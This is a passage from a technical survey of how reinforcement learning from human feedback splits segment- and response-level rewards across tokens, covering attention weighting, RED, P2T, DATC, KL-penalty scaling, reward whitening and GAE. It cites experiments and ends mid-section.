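When a transformer processes a token, attention weights determine how much information it takes from each token in view. These weights are positive and sum to one, which makes them convenient for dividing a reward. Chan and colleagues take the weights from the reward model's last layer, at the position where it computes the score. They average the weights over the layer's attention heads and rescale them to sum to one over the response. Each token's reward is its weight times the reward for the whole response. The same method could divide a segment's reward, using the attention weights at the segment's final token.

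Attention weights were tested in the same experiments as the even spread, so only the split differed. On movie reviews, the average reward was 8.32 with attention weights and 6.60 with the even spread. The advantage was much smaller on summaries (9.18 against 9.03) and dialogue (6.55 against 6.44). In dialogue, attention weights scored 0.77 points higher than putting the reward on the last token, and the even spread alone scored 0.66 points higher.

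Attention weights are never negative, so every token's share has the same sign as the segment's reward. If a segment contains a good phrase and a bad phrase that both receive high attention, PPO rewards both or penalizes both. *SCAR* (2025) describes attention as only a heuristic proxy for importance. It instead uses Shapley values, a method from game theory that credits each piece of text with its average marginal contribution to the score.

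*ATTNSR* (2026) uses the policy's own attention to reward the steps of an agent that acts in a text environment. It traces attention backward from the final step, directly and through intermediate steps, to get each earlier step's share $p_k$. The reward for step $k$ is

$$s_k = 0.25\, C\,(R - \bar R)\,p_k ,$$

where $R$ is the outcome reward, $\bar R$ is its running average, and $C$ is a measure between 0 and 1 of how strong, concentrated and consistent the attention is. PPO receives $s_k$ on the step's last token, so this method divides a reward across steps and uses last-token placement within them.

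The step rewards are added to the outcome reward, so they change the total. With $\bar R = 0.6$ and $C = 1$, the total is 1.10 instead of 1 for a success and −0.15 instead of 0 for a failure. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the number of held-out tasks solved rose from 250 to 266 out of 274. A control whose step rewards grew with the step number solved 253, which suggests that attention helped choose the steps. But the control also dropped the confidence factor $C$, and each method had only one training run. The method brought no clear gain on WebShop, a shopping benchmark with shorter episodes.

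### Differences between successive scores

A reward model that reads from left to right can also score the response after every token. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, give each token the change it makes:

$$\tilde r_t = r_\phi(x, y_{\le t}) - r_\phi(x, y_{<t}) .$$

This method gives each token a difference reward, which is the change in score when that token is added. Other researchers do the same for sentences and reasoning steps. Unlike attention shares, these rewards can be positive for one token and negative for the next. When an answer to the question "Did Walt Disney create Mickey Mouse?" begins with "Yes", that token gets the largest reward. The rewards add up to the response's score minus the prompt's, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

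With $\gamma = \lambda = 1$, the return-to-go is $r_\phi(x,y) - r_\phi(x,y_{<t})$. The second term is fixed before the policy chooses token $t$, so it acts only as a baseline. RED therefore has the same expected gradient as last-token placement, so any benefit must come from less noise, a more accurate critic, or setting $\lambda$ below 1.

Li and colleagues compared it with PPO on the last-token reward and with attention weights. The table gives average reward-model scores on the test prompts of Nectar, a question-answering dataset, and TL;DR, a summarization dataset.

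| Dataset and policy | Before PPO | Last token | Attention weights | RED |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nectar, LLaMA-7B | −1.845 | 1.455 | −0.428 | 3.475 |
| Nectar, LLaMA3-8B | 2.513 | 3.965 | 2.482 | 5.625 |
| TL;DR, LLaMA-7B | −0.051 | 0.218 | 0.151 | 0.222 |
| TL;DR, LLaMA3-8B | −0.096 | 1.883 | 1.682 | 1.986 |

Attention weights did worse than last-token placement in all four cases, whereas Chan and colleagues found the opposite. Li and colleagues suggest that attention doesn't capture how the reward model arrives at its score. Whether attention weighting helps seems to depend on the reward model and the task, so adopting it without testing would be risky.

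The table doesn't include an even split, so it can't separate the value of accurate placement from the value of having a reward on every token. In a test that partly addresses this, Li and colleagues added random noise to each token's reward, as large as the natural variation within the response, and adjusted the last token's reward to keep the total the same. Training with the noisy rewards still beat last-token placement. This suggests that RED is robust, but also that precise placement may not be the main source of its gains.

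Like other difference rewards, RED needs meaningful scores for unfinished text, but preference training compares only complete responses. The same problem would arise within a segment, because a segment reward model learns from scores at segment ends.

### Replacing one token at a time

The method in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, called P2T (process-to-token), avoids scoring unfinished steps. It starts from a process reward model's score $R$ for a complete reasoning step and estimates how much each token in the step contributed to it:

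1. Define the influence of token $t$ as the drop in the score when a blank token replaces it, $I_t = R - R_{t \leftarrow \varnothing}$. The blank is the reward model's padding token, which almost never appears inside a response.
2. Approximate all the influences at once. Computing them exactly would take one extra scoring pass per token. P2T instead uses the gradient of the score with respect to the token's embedding $e_t$, the vector that represents the token at the model's input:

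$$I_t \approx \nabla_{e_t} R^{\top}\,(e_t - e_\varnothing) .$$

3. Turn the influences into weights that sum to one within the step, $w_t = |I_t| / \sum_k |I_k|$.
4. Set the token's reward to $R + \eta\, w_t R$, with $\eta = 0.5$ by default.
5. Add this reward to the response's GRPO advantage, without summing over later tokens.

The first term in step 4 is the unweighted step reward. P2T keeps it as a baseline because the gradient is a noisy estimate of influence, and a few bad estimates could otherwise dominate training. With this baseline, the token rewards no longer sum to the step reward $R$. A step of $n$ tokens receives $(n + 0.5)R$ in total, because P2T repeats $R$ on every token and divides a further $0.5R$ unevenly among them. With the weights from the running example, the five tokens get −1.30, −1.05, −1.05, −1.05 and −1.05, for a total of −5.5.

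P2T beat GRPO trained only on outcome rewards on all 40 combinations of model and benchmark. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 26.4% to 35.8% for LLaMA3.2-3B-Instruct and from 50.4% to 57.2% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the uneven split, because P2T also adds a process reward model. Setting $\eta = 0$ does isolate it, by removing the weights while keeping the process reward. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy was 50.6% without the weights and 53.8% with them.

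That is a surprisingly large effect for such a small change. In a 100-token step, the average token's reward goes from $R$ to $1.005R$, and even a token with a fifth of all the influence gets only $1.10R$. Accuracy also hardly varied with the strength of the bonus, staying between 53.2% and 53.8% for values of $\eta$ from 0.25 to 1. Influence may be concentrated on very few tokens, or the single run with $\eta = 0$ may have been unlucky. Repeating the $\eta = 0$ run several times would help settle this.

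The choice of blank token mattered more. Accuracy fell to 52.5% with the average of all embeddings, 51.4% with a vector of zeros, and 50.3% with the token that marks the end of a response. The end marker did slightly worse than using no weights, probably because it is closely tied to whether a solution is complete, so inserting it changes the score for reasons unrelated to the token it replaces.

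P2T ignores the sign of the influence, so in a good step, a token that lowered the score can get a larger bonus than one that raised it slightly. A signed version uses $R + \eta\,\text{sign}(I_t)\,w_t|R|$. If the first token of the running example's middle segment had raised the score, it would get −0.70 rather than −1.30. Accuracy was 52.6% with the signed version and 53.8% with the unsigned one, even though the signed version seems fairer. The paper's tentative explanation is that the positive and negative terms within a step don't balance. The gap is small enough that chance could also explain it.

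### Gradients that account for the policy's alternatives

Replacing a token with a blank measures how much the reward model relies on it. Training instead makes the token more or less likely relative to the other tokens the policy could have chosen. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of that change.

Their method, DATC, uses the reward model's gradient to estimate a score $v_t(b)$ for every candidate token $b$ at position $t$. Let $p_t(b)$ be the policy's probability for $b$, and let $C_t(b)$ be $v_t(b)$ minus the policy's average score at that position. The credit for the sampled token $y_t$ is

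$$d_t = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big[p_t(y_t)\,C_t(y_t) - \sum_b p_t(b)^2\, C_t(b)\Big],$$

where $\sigma$ is the scale that GRPO uses to normalize rewards. It is positive if making $y_t$ more likely should raise the reward.

With only two candidates, if the sampled token has probability $p$ and scores $\Delta$ higher than the alternative, the formula gives it a credit of $2p(1-p)^2\Delta/\sigma$. This is $0.25\,\Delta/\sigma$ at $p = 0.5$ but only about $0.005\,\Delta/\sigma$ at $p = 0.95$. A token that was almost certain gets almost no credit, even if it strongly affects the reward model's score, because training can't make it much more likely.

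For a response of $n$ tokens with GRPO advantage $A$, the weights are $w_t = n\,\text{softmax}_t(A d/\tau)$, and each token's advantage becomes $A w_t$. The temperature $\tau$ is set to keep the weights between 0.25 and 4. The weights average one over the response, so its total advantage stays the same. Dividing them by $n$ would make them sum to one, so the same calculation could split a segment reward among its tokens.

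Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base with several methods from the same starting point and with the same optimization settings:

| Method | AlpacaEval, raw (%) | Arena-Hard v2.0 (%) | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 7.00 | 3.15 | 6.53 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 37.39 | 28.49 | 7.70 |
| P2T | 36.40 | 29.68 | 7.66 |
| RED | 13.21 | 22.30 | 6.93 |
| DATC | 49.57 | 39.31 | 7.99 |
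| DATC, weights shuffled | 32.62 | 26.99 | 7.51 |
| DATC, direction removed | 1.53 | 1.23 | 2.71 |

The shuffled run is the best evidence in this literature that which tokens get the weight matters. It uses the same set of weights in each response but assigns them to random positions, and its AlpacaEval win rate is 17 points lower than the unshuffled run's. It also does worse than equal weights, so unevenness alone doesn't help. Human evaluators also ranked DATC first, choosing its answer as the best of four on 65% of 120 prompts, against 17% for GRPO.

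The run with direction removed is harder to interpret. It replaces $d_t$ with the product of the two gradients' sizes, which is never negative, and still multiplies this product by $A$. Tokens with large gradients therefore get extra reinforcement in good responses and reduced suppression in bad ones, so training is biased toward them whether or not they help. The collapse may come more from this bias than from the missing information about direction.

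DATC's gain was also much smaller on a model that was already instruction-tuned. Qwen3-14B-Instruct improved from 72.80% to 73.66% on AlpacaEval, with a standard deviation of 1.59 points across three seeds. The poor result for RED is weak evidence about how RED would perform in PPO, because RED's theoretical guarantee concerns rewards that the algorithm sums over later tokens, whereas standard GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage.

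### Totals, later text and cost

The methods differ in ways that matter for anyone adapting them to segment rewards:

| Method | What it divides | Effect on the total | Weights depend on text up to | Extra computation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention weights | Whole-response score | None | End of response | Almost none |
| *ATTNSR* | Added reward, across steps | Adds up to ±0.25 | End of episode | No extra sampling; running time not measured |
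| RED | Whole-response score | Subtracts a constant per prompt | Current token | Almost none |
| P2T | Step reward | Multiplies it by $n + 0.5$ | End of step | One backward pass through the reward model |
| DATC | Whole-response advantage | None | End of response | 5.7% to 9.1% more GPU time |

RED is the only one of these splits that PPO can use without biasing the gradient, because the rewards in the others depend on later tokens. DATC also requires the policy and the reward model to share a vocabulary, because it matches each candidate token to its embedding in the reward model.

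There is also an argument against dividing credit too finely. *GEAR* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy's predictions with those of the same model when it has seen the correct solution. The two often diverge sharply at a word such as "so" or "but" and then agree again, even though the reasoning is still wrong. GEAR therefore gives every token in such a stretch the weight of its first token. By this reasoning, weights of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 may identify where a mistake began but understate how much of the text belongs to it.

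None of these experiments divides rewards within the short, entropy-based segments that Yin and colleagues use. A better split would probably help less there than in long reasoning steps or whole responses, because under PPO with $\lambda = 1$ it could improve credit only for each segment's later tokens, which tend to be more predictable.

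## The scale of segment rewards against the per-token KL penalty

The KL penalty applies to every token and is added after the segment rewards are normalized and placed, so normalization and placement both affect how strongly a given $\beta$ holds the policy near the reference model.

Take the running example with $\beta = 0.01$, and suppose every token has a log-ratio of 0.5, meaning that the policy gives it about 1.65 times the reference model's probability. The penalty is then 0.005 per token and 0.05 for the whole response. The finished reward vectors are:

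| Token | 1 | 2 | 3–6, each | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last-token placement | −0.005 | 0.595 | −0.005 | −1.005 | −0.005 | −0.005 | 0.995 | 0.55 |
| Even split | 0.295 | 0.295 | −0.205 | −0.205 | 0.328 | 0.328 | 0.328 | 0.55 |
| Repetition | 0.595 | 0.595 | −1.005 | −1.005 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 | −0.85 |

With the even split, each token in the middle segment has a segment reward of −0.2 and a penalty of 0.005, a ratio of 40 to 1 in size. With last-token placement, the ratio is 200 to 1 on token 7, and tokens 3 to 6 have only the penalty. Under both rules, the segment's total reward has size 1.0 and its total penalty is 0.025, so the ratio over the whole segment is 40 to 1.

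When the segment reward is placed on the segment's last token, the KL penalty is the only immediate reward the earlier tokens receive. This makes little difference at $\lambda = 1$, where each token's return-to-go includes the full segment reward. At lower values of $\lambda$, if the critic hasn't learned to predict the segment's score, the penalty makes up a larger share of the early tokens' advantages. PPO then pulls the policy toward the reference model on those tokens, whether the segment is good or bad.

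Repetition multiplies each segment's reward by the segment's length but doesn't change the penalty, so the ratio of reward to penalty for the middle segment rises to 200 to 1. For a 15-token segment, a $\beta$ of 0.01 restrains the policy about as much as 0.0007 would under the other two rules. No single change to $\beta$ can correct this for every segment, because the factor varies with segment length. Yin and colleagues kept $\beta$ at 0.01 when they tested repetition, so weak regularization may have contributed to its poor results, along with the effect on length that they describe.

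### How the number of segments changes the strength of β

The effect of reward scale can be made exact. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, give the policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $R$ is the total reward of the response. Only the ratio $R/\beta$ matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving $\beta$.

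A normalized whole-response reward has a standard deviation of about 1. So does each normalized segment reward, but PPO adds the segment rewards up. If the $K$ segment rewards in a response are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{K}$. The table applies this to a 600-token answer, assuming 15-token segments and unit variance for each reward.

| Reward model | Rewards per answer | Standard deviation of the total | $\beta$ that matches 0.01 with a whole-response reward |
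| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole response | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Segment | 40 | 6.3 | 0.063 |
| Token | 600 | 24.5 | 0.245 |

So the same $\beta$ regularizes about six times less with segment rewards than with a whole-response reward. Real segment rewards are probably correlated, since a good answer tends to have good segments throughout. With an average correlation of $c$ between segments, the standard deviation of the total is

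$$\sqrt{K\,[1 + (K-1)\,c\,]},$$

which is 14 for 40 segments and a correlation of only 0.1. Some of that correlation may come from the prompt, though. If an easy prompt raises the reward of every possible response equally, the increase cancels in the formula for $\pi^*$. The figures in the table are therefore rough.

The simplest correction is to raise $\beta$, or equivalently to divide all segment rewards by a constant such as 6.3. Dividing by each response's own $\sqrt{K}$ would be worse, because the reward for an early segment would depend on how much text came after it.

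### Reward whitening

Some PPO code rescales the finished reward vector again before computing advantages. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, document this optional step, called reward whitening, in OpenAI's early RLHF code. The function takes all the token rewards in a minibatch, KL penalties included, and computes their mean $m$ and variance $s^2$. PPO calls it with the setting `shift_mean=False`, which produces

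$$r_t^{\text{white}} = \frac{r_t - m}{\sqrt{s^2 + 10^{-8}}} + m .$$

The setting's name is confusing. The function always subtracts the mean, and `False` tells it to add the mean back after dividing. Ignoring the tiny constant, the result can be rewritten as

$$r_t^{\text{white}} = \frac{r_t}{s} + m\Big(1 - \frac{1}{s}\Big).$$

The first term divides the segment reward and the KL penalty by the same number, so their ratio does not change. The second term adds the same amount to every token.

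The next table treats the running example as a whole minibatch and leaves KL out of the mean and standard deviation.

| Placement | Mean $m$ | Standard deviation $s$ | Penalty of 0.005 after division | Amount added to every token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last-token placement | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.010 | −0.064 |
| Even split | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.019 | −0.171 |
| Repetition | −0.08 | 0.93 | 0.005 | +0.006 |

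For the even split, whitening turns the middle segment's −0.2 per token into −0.77 and the penalty into 0.019, so the ratio is still 40 to 1. The penalty looks larger under the even split than under last-token placement only because spreading a reward out lowers the standard deviation across tokens, so that standard deviation is a poor guide to the penalty's strength.

The added amount deserves more attention than the division because, under the even split, it is about nine times the size of the whitened KL penalty and accumulates with every extra token. When the mean reward is positive and the standard deviation is below 1, the added amount is negative, so whitening favors shorter answers than division alone would.

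Huang and colleagues found that reward whitening shortened their model's summaries of Reddit posts. Judges preferred summaries from the model trained with whitening less often overall, but about equally often when the researchers compared summaries of similar length. The researchers don't explain why the summaries got shorter, but the amount whitening adds to each token's reward may be part of the cause. In one completion they show, the reward model's score is 4.50 and every other reward is only a KL term. If a minibatch consisted of 50-token summaries like that one, whitening would add about −0.05 to each token's reward.

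This side effect could be useful with segment rewards. Suppose the policy has improved until its segments average 0.3 after normalization, and each segment's reward is split evenly across 15 tokens. The mean token reward is then 0.02 and the standard deviation is about 0.067. Division alone would raise the mean to 0.3, but the added amount brings it back down to 0.02, while differences between segments stay 15 times larger. Whitening therefore removes most of the bonus for writing more segments of average quality, relative to the reward for writing better ones. But the correction depends on minibatch statistics, so its size varies from one minibatch to the next.

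### Advantage whitening

Advantage whitening is a separate step after GAE. It subtracts the mean of the advantages and divides by their standard deviation, without adding the mean back. This cancels any common factor that scales all the rewards and KL penalties. If the rewards, the penalties and the critic's predictions all double, every advantage doubles, but the whitened advantages stay the same. When PPO uses both kinds of whitening, the division in reward whitening therefore has almost no direct effect on the policy update, although it still changes the size of the critic's targets.

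Advantage whitening can't restore the balance between reward and KL. If segment rewards are six times larger and the penalties are unchanged, the whitened advantages are about the same size as before, but the KL part of each one is smaller. Logged advantage sizes would therefore look normal even though the policy was regularized much less.

Subtracting a constant from every advantage leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged, whereas adding a constant to every reward changes how much the policy gains from a longer answer.

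### The β values that researchers have used

Yin and colleagues used $\beta = 0.01$ with whole-response, sentence, segment and token rewards. Huang and colleagues used 0.05 with whole-response rewards in their 2024 summarization work. These values aren't directly comparable because Huang and colleagues shifted the reward model's scores so that the reference summaries averaged zero, but didn't divide the scores by their standard deviation. That standard deviation was about 1.9 on validation data for their 6.9-billion-parameter reward model, so 0.05 corresponds to about 0.026 on a unit scale. By the estimate for 40 independent segments, 0.01 with segment rewards corresponds to about 0.0016, which is about one-sixteenth of Huang and colleagues' rescaled value.

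Weak regularization can harm output quality when the reward is learned. In two of Huang and colleagues' runs with one-billion-parameter models, the summed KL reached about 50 and 85, giving penalties of about 2.5 and 4.3 points at $\beta = 0.05$. Both policies still had a net gain in reward even after the penalty was subtracted. But GPT-3.5, as judge, rated their summaries better than the human-written references less than 20% of the time, and some outputs had words run together without spaces.

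Yin and colleagues say they tuned their baselines enough for a fair comparison, but they kept the default $\beta$ throughout. Their comparisons therefore change both how finely the reward model scores the text and how strongly the KL penalty restrains the policy relative to the rewards. A whole-response run with a lower $\beta$ might close some of the gap to segment rewards. Segment rewards may also have done well despite too little regularization, in which case they would do better with a higher $\beta$.

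Other experiments don't settle which is more likely. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found that lower values of $\beta$ gave higher accuracy in models trained on math problems with checkable answers. A program that checks the final answer is harder to exploit than a learned reward model, so the result may not hold for open-ended conversation. The clearest test would be to try several values of $\beta$ with each kind of reward and compare policies that reached the same measured KL from the reference model. Tang and Munos compare regularization methods this way, by plotting reward against KL.

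### Moving the penalty from the reward to the loss

GRPO popularized moving the KL penalty out of the reward and into the training loss as a separate term. The reward vector then contains only segment rewards, and the software differentiates the KL term directly.

This removes a component from the critic's targets. With KL in the reward, the undiscounted return-to-go at token $t$ includes

$$-\beta \sum_{i=t}^{n} k_i ,$$

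and the critic has to predict it. In the running example this is −0.05 at the first token and −0.005 at the last. With last-token placement, moving KL to the loss changes the return-to-go from 0.55 to 0.60 at token 1 and from −0.04 to 0 at token 3. The amounts are larger in long answers: with 600 tokens and an average log-ratio of 0.1, the missing component is −0.6 at the start. It also changes whenever the policy moves relative to the reference model, even if the reward model's scores stay the same, so the critic has one less moving target.

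Moving the KL penalty from the reward to the loss also changes how normalization affects it. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that PPO normalizes the reward and the KL penalty together, while GRPO normalizes only the reward and adds the KL loss unscaled. Suppose the advantages have a standard deviation of 0.3 before whitening. Dividing by 0.3 makes the reward part of the update 3.3 times stronger but leaves the KL loss unchanged, so a $\beta$ of 0.01 in the loss acts like 0.003 in the reward.

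When the KL penalty is in the loss, the same $\beta$ would regularize last-token placement and the even split by different amounts if their advantages differed in spread, which matters when comparing placement rules.

### Three estimators of the KL divergence

Computing the KL divergence exactly would require summing over every possible response, so software estimates it from the sampled tokens. The three common estimators are called K1, K2 and K3. PPO subtracts K1, which is the plain log-ratio $k_t$.

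| Estimator | Formula | At $k_t = 0.5$ | At $k_t = -0.5$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K1 | $k_t$ | 0.500 | −0.500 |
| K2 | $k_t^2/2$ | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| K3 | $e^{-k_t} - 1 + k_t$ | 0.107 | 0.149 |

K1 and K3 both equal the true divergence on average over the policy's samples, and K3 is usually less noisy. K2 is slightly off on average. A good estimate of the divergence doesn't necessarily have a good gradient, so these properties alone don't make K3 the best choice.

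The divergence depends on the policy in two ways: through the probabilities in the formula and through which responses the policy samples. For an estimator $\widehat{D}$, the full gradient is therefore

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\widehat{D}\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \widehat{D}\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\widehat{D}\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

Putting the KL estimator in the loss gives only the first part of the gradient, and putting it in the reward gives only the second. For K1 the first part is zero on average, so K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient, while K1 in the loss adds noise without regularizing.

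To compare the other options, Liu and colleagues treat the whole response as a single action and work out the number that multiplies $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ in each case. Here $k$ is the log-ratio of the action:

| Arrangement | Multiplier | At $k = 0.5$ | At $k = 3$ | At $k = -3$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K1 in the reward, or K2 in the loss | $k$ | 0.50 | 3.00 | −3.0 |
| K3 in the loss | $1 - e^{-k}$ | 0.39 | 0.95 | −19.1 |
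| K1 in the loss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

K3 used in the loss, as in GRPO, is close to the correct value when the policy is near the reference model. Further away, it applies very little correction to tokens that the policy has made much more likely, and a very large one to sampled tokens that the policy has made much less likely.

K1 in the reward and K2 in the loss are no longer equivalent when the software sums a separate loss for each token. Tang and Munos show that such a loss leaves out a token's effect on the KL terms of later tokens. In the running example, K1 in the reward multiplies the first token's gradient by the sum of all ten log-ratios, 5.0, before any baseline is subtracted. A token-level K2 loss multiplies it by only 0.5. The token-level loss therefore gives the policy no signal to avoid an opening that leads to text far from the reference model.

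When K3 is used in the reward, its average value is correct, but the table of estimators shows that it penalizes a token with a log-ratio of −0.5 more than one with 0.5. The first token is already less likely under the policy than under the reference model, and the larger penalty makes it less likely still. K1 gives that token a bonus, which moves its probability back toward the reference model's. The derivation by Shah and colleagues shows that K3 in the reward contributes the correct gradient plus a term that pushes the policy away from the reference model, as measured by the KL divergence with the two models reversed. When the models are close, the two divergences are nearly equal, so the two effects should almost cancel, leaving very little regularization.

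### Experiments with the estimators

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems with K1 or K3, in the reward or in the loss, at $\beta$ values from 0.05 to 1. The results broadly followed the theory:

| Arrangement | Correct gradient on fresh samples | Training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| K1 in the reward | Yes | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | No | Unstable in several runs |
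| K3 in the reward | No | Partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ |
| K3 in the loss | No | Stable |

Of the two stable arrangements, K1 in the reward did better. At $\beta = 0.05$, its average relative advantage for Qwen was 6.2% on math tests and 19.1% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, it was 15.9% on math and 3.7% on the science questions.

A correct gradient may not fully explain the difference in performance. Performance fell as $\beta$ rose, so an arrangement that restrained the policy less at the same $\beta$ would also have scored better. Shah and colleagues found the reversed KL divergence stayed lower during training with K3 in the loss, which fits this explanation, though they say their measurements don't directly explain the difference. A further test at $\beta = 0.1$ is better evidence that the gradient itself matters. They put each estimator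 in both the reward and the loss, which gives a correct gradient for K3 too. Both versions beat K3 in the loss alone, and the K3 version did best of all on the science questions.

Liu and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO and a much higher $\beta$ of 0.5. Using K1 in the loss was nearly indistinguishable from using no KL penalty, as the theory predicts. K2 in the loss kept the policy closer to the reference model than K3 did, with less variation in reward.

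The choice of estimator seems to matter less when the policy stays near the reference model. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on math and found that a correct token-level gradient and K3 in the loss reached about the same reward at a given KL. The difference was large when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, because the two models start far apart. Including each token's effect on later KL terms also helped in the imitation task. Segment rewards with an untuned $\beta$ may let the policy drift further than a whole-response reward does, in which case the choice of estimator would matter more.

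PPO usually takes several gradient steps on each batch of responses, so the policy being updated is no longer exactly the one that sampled them. None of the four arrangements then gives an exactly correct gradient. PPO's probability ratio and clipping at least apply to a penalty in the reward, whereas Liu and colleagues note that implementations with KL in the loss usually leave out the corresponding correction. According to Shah and colleagues, *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that multiplying each token's KL loss by the probability ratio corrects the token-level gradient.

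Shah and colleagues found that training with K1 in the reward stayed stable when they split each batch of 1,024 responses into smaller updates of 256. In another test, training ran well ahead of sampling, so the responses came from older versions of the policy. Training stayed stable with either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, but became unstable without a KL penalty.

These experiments rewarded complete answers, mostly in mathematics, and used algorithms without a critic. The evidence favors keeping K1 in the reward for PPO with segment rewards, but it gives little indication of how much a critic would gain from targets without the KL terms.

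## How generalized advantage estimation carries a segment's reward backward

GAE gives a reward less weight at tokens further before it. With $\gamma = 1$, a token $d$ positions before a reward receives it with direct weight $\lambda^d$. At $\lambda = 0.95$, this weight halves about every 13.5 tokens, so moving a reward within a 20-token segment can substantially change its direct weight at earlier tokens.

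### Direct weights in a 20-token segment

Take a segment of $n$ tokens with reward $R$, and leave out the critic's predictions for now. A token $d$ positions before the end of the segment receives $R$ multiplied by

$$w^{\text{last}} = \lambda^{d}, \qquad w^{\text{even}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{l=0}^{d}\lambda^{l} = \frac{1-\lambda^{d+1}}{n(1-\lambda)} .$$

For $n = 20$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the denominator is exactly 1, so the even split's weight is $1 - 0.95^{d+1}$.

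| Token | 1 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last-token placement, $\lambda = 0.95$ | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Even split, $\lambda = 0.95$ | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Last-token placement, $\lambda = 1$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Even split, $\lambda = 1$ | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

At $\lambda = 0.95$, the two rules give about the same direct credit to token 7, 13 tokens before the end. The even split gives more direct credit than last-token placement to earlier tokens and less to later ones. The average direct credit per token is 0.64 with last-token placement and 0.39 with the even split.

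Both weights at the segment's first token shrink by the same factor for any earlier token, such as $0.95^{50}$ for a token 50 positions earlier, so the even split gives every token before the segment 1.7 times as much direct credit.

### What the critic adds

The direct weights are only part of the advantage. Rearranging the GAE sum separates the rewards from the critic's predictions:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{n'-t} \lambda^l r_{t+l} \;+\; (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=0}^{n'-t} \lambda^l V(s_{t+l+1}) \;-\; V(s_t),$$

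where $n'$ is the length of the response. The second sum replaces what the first one loses. If the critic already predicts a low reward after the segment's first token, that prediction lowers the first token's advantage long before the reward itself arrives.

Suppose the first token settles the segment's reward, and the critic then predicts a fraction $q$ of whatever reward remains. Before subtracting the baseline $V(s_t)$, the first token receives $0.38 + 0.62q$ of the reward under last-token placement and $0.64 + 0.36q$ under the even split. For a segment reward of −3:

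| Critic | Last-token placement | Even split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicts nothing ($q = 0$) | −1.13 | −1.92 |
| Predicts half ($q = 0.5$) | −2.07 | −2.46 |
| Exact ($q = 1$) | −3.00 | −3.00 |

The exact case illustrates a general result. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015), which introduced GAE under that name, shows that a $\lambda$ below 1 biases the policy gradient only if the critic is inaccurate.

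GAE is also related to potential-based reward shaping. If the critic's prediction serves as the potential, the shaped reward for each token is the prediction error $\delta_t$, and GAE is the sum of these shaped rewards with an extra discount of $\lambda$. A good critic moves credit earlier, to the token that changed the expected reward, so little delayed reward remains for the discount to shrink.

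Unlike lowering $\lambda$, lowering $\gamma$ biases the gradient even with an exact critic, because the critic then also predicts discounted rewards. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) explains that $\gamma$ is usually set to 1 to avoid penalizing long completions relative to short ones. This leaves only $\lambda$ to balance bias against noise.

Even an exact critic does not restore the credit that the even split takes from the later tokens of a segment.

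### Penalties on long answers

Yin and colleagues suggested that last-token placement dilutes very negative segment rewards, and a $\lambda$ below 1 could be the reason. The first token of a segment matters most here, because the policy could have ended the response there instead. With an uninformative critic and a 20-token segment, that token receives only 59% as much of the penalty under last-token placement as under the even split.

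This alone doesn't explain longer answers, because last-token placement weakens rewards for good segments by the same factor. It would favor length only if the lost credit were mostly negative. That could happen if the critic learned to predict ordinary segments fairly well but missed the rare, very negative ones that Yin and colleagues found in long samples. They did not report the critic's errors, so this remains a guess. If their runs used $\lambda = 1$, the mechanism could not operate.

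At $\lambda = 0.95$, little of a segment's penalty directly reaches tokens far before it under either rule. A token 100 positions before the bad segment receives a direct weight of 0.004 under the even split and 0.002 under last-token placement. If an early phrase such as "Here are ten reasons" leads to a weak ninth reason, almost all of the phrase's penalty must come through the critic.

### Segmental advantage estimation

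In January 2026 Gong and colleagues proposed segmental advantage estimation (SAE), which applies the decay once per segment instead of once per token. GAE is a weighted average of the $k$-step estimates for every $k$. Each estimate adds up the next $k$ rewards, uses the critic's prediction for everything after them, and subtracts the baseline. Gong and colleagues argue that a prediction made in the middle of a phrase adds more error than information, so SAE keeps only the estimates that end at a segment boundary or at the end of the response.

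After some algebra, the change to GAE's backward pass is small:

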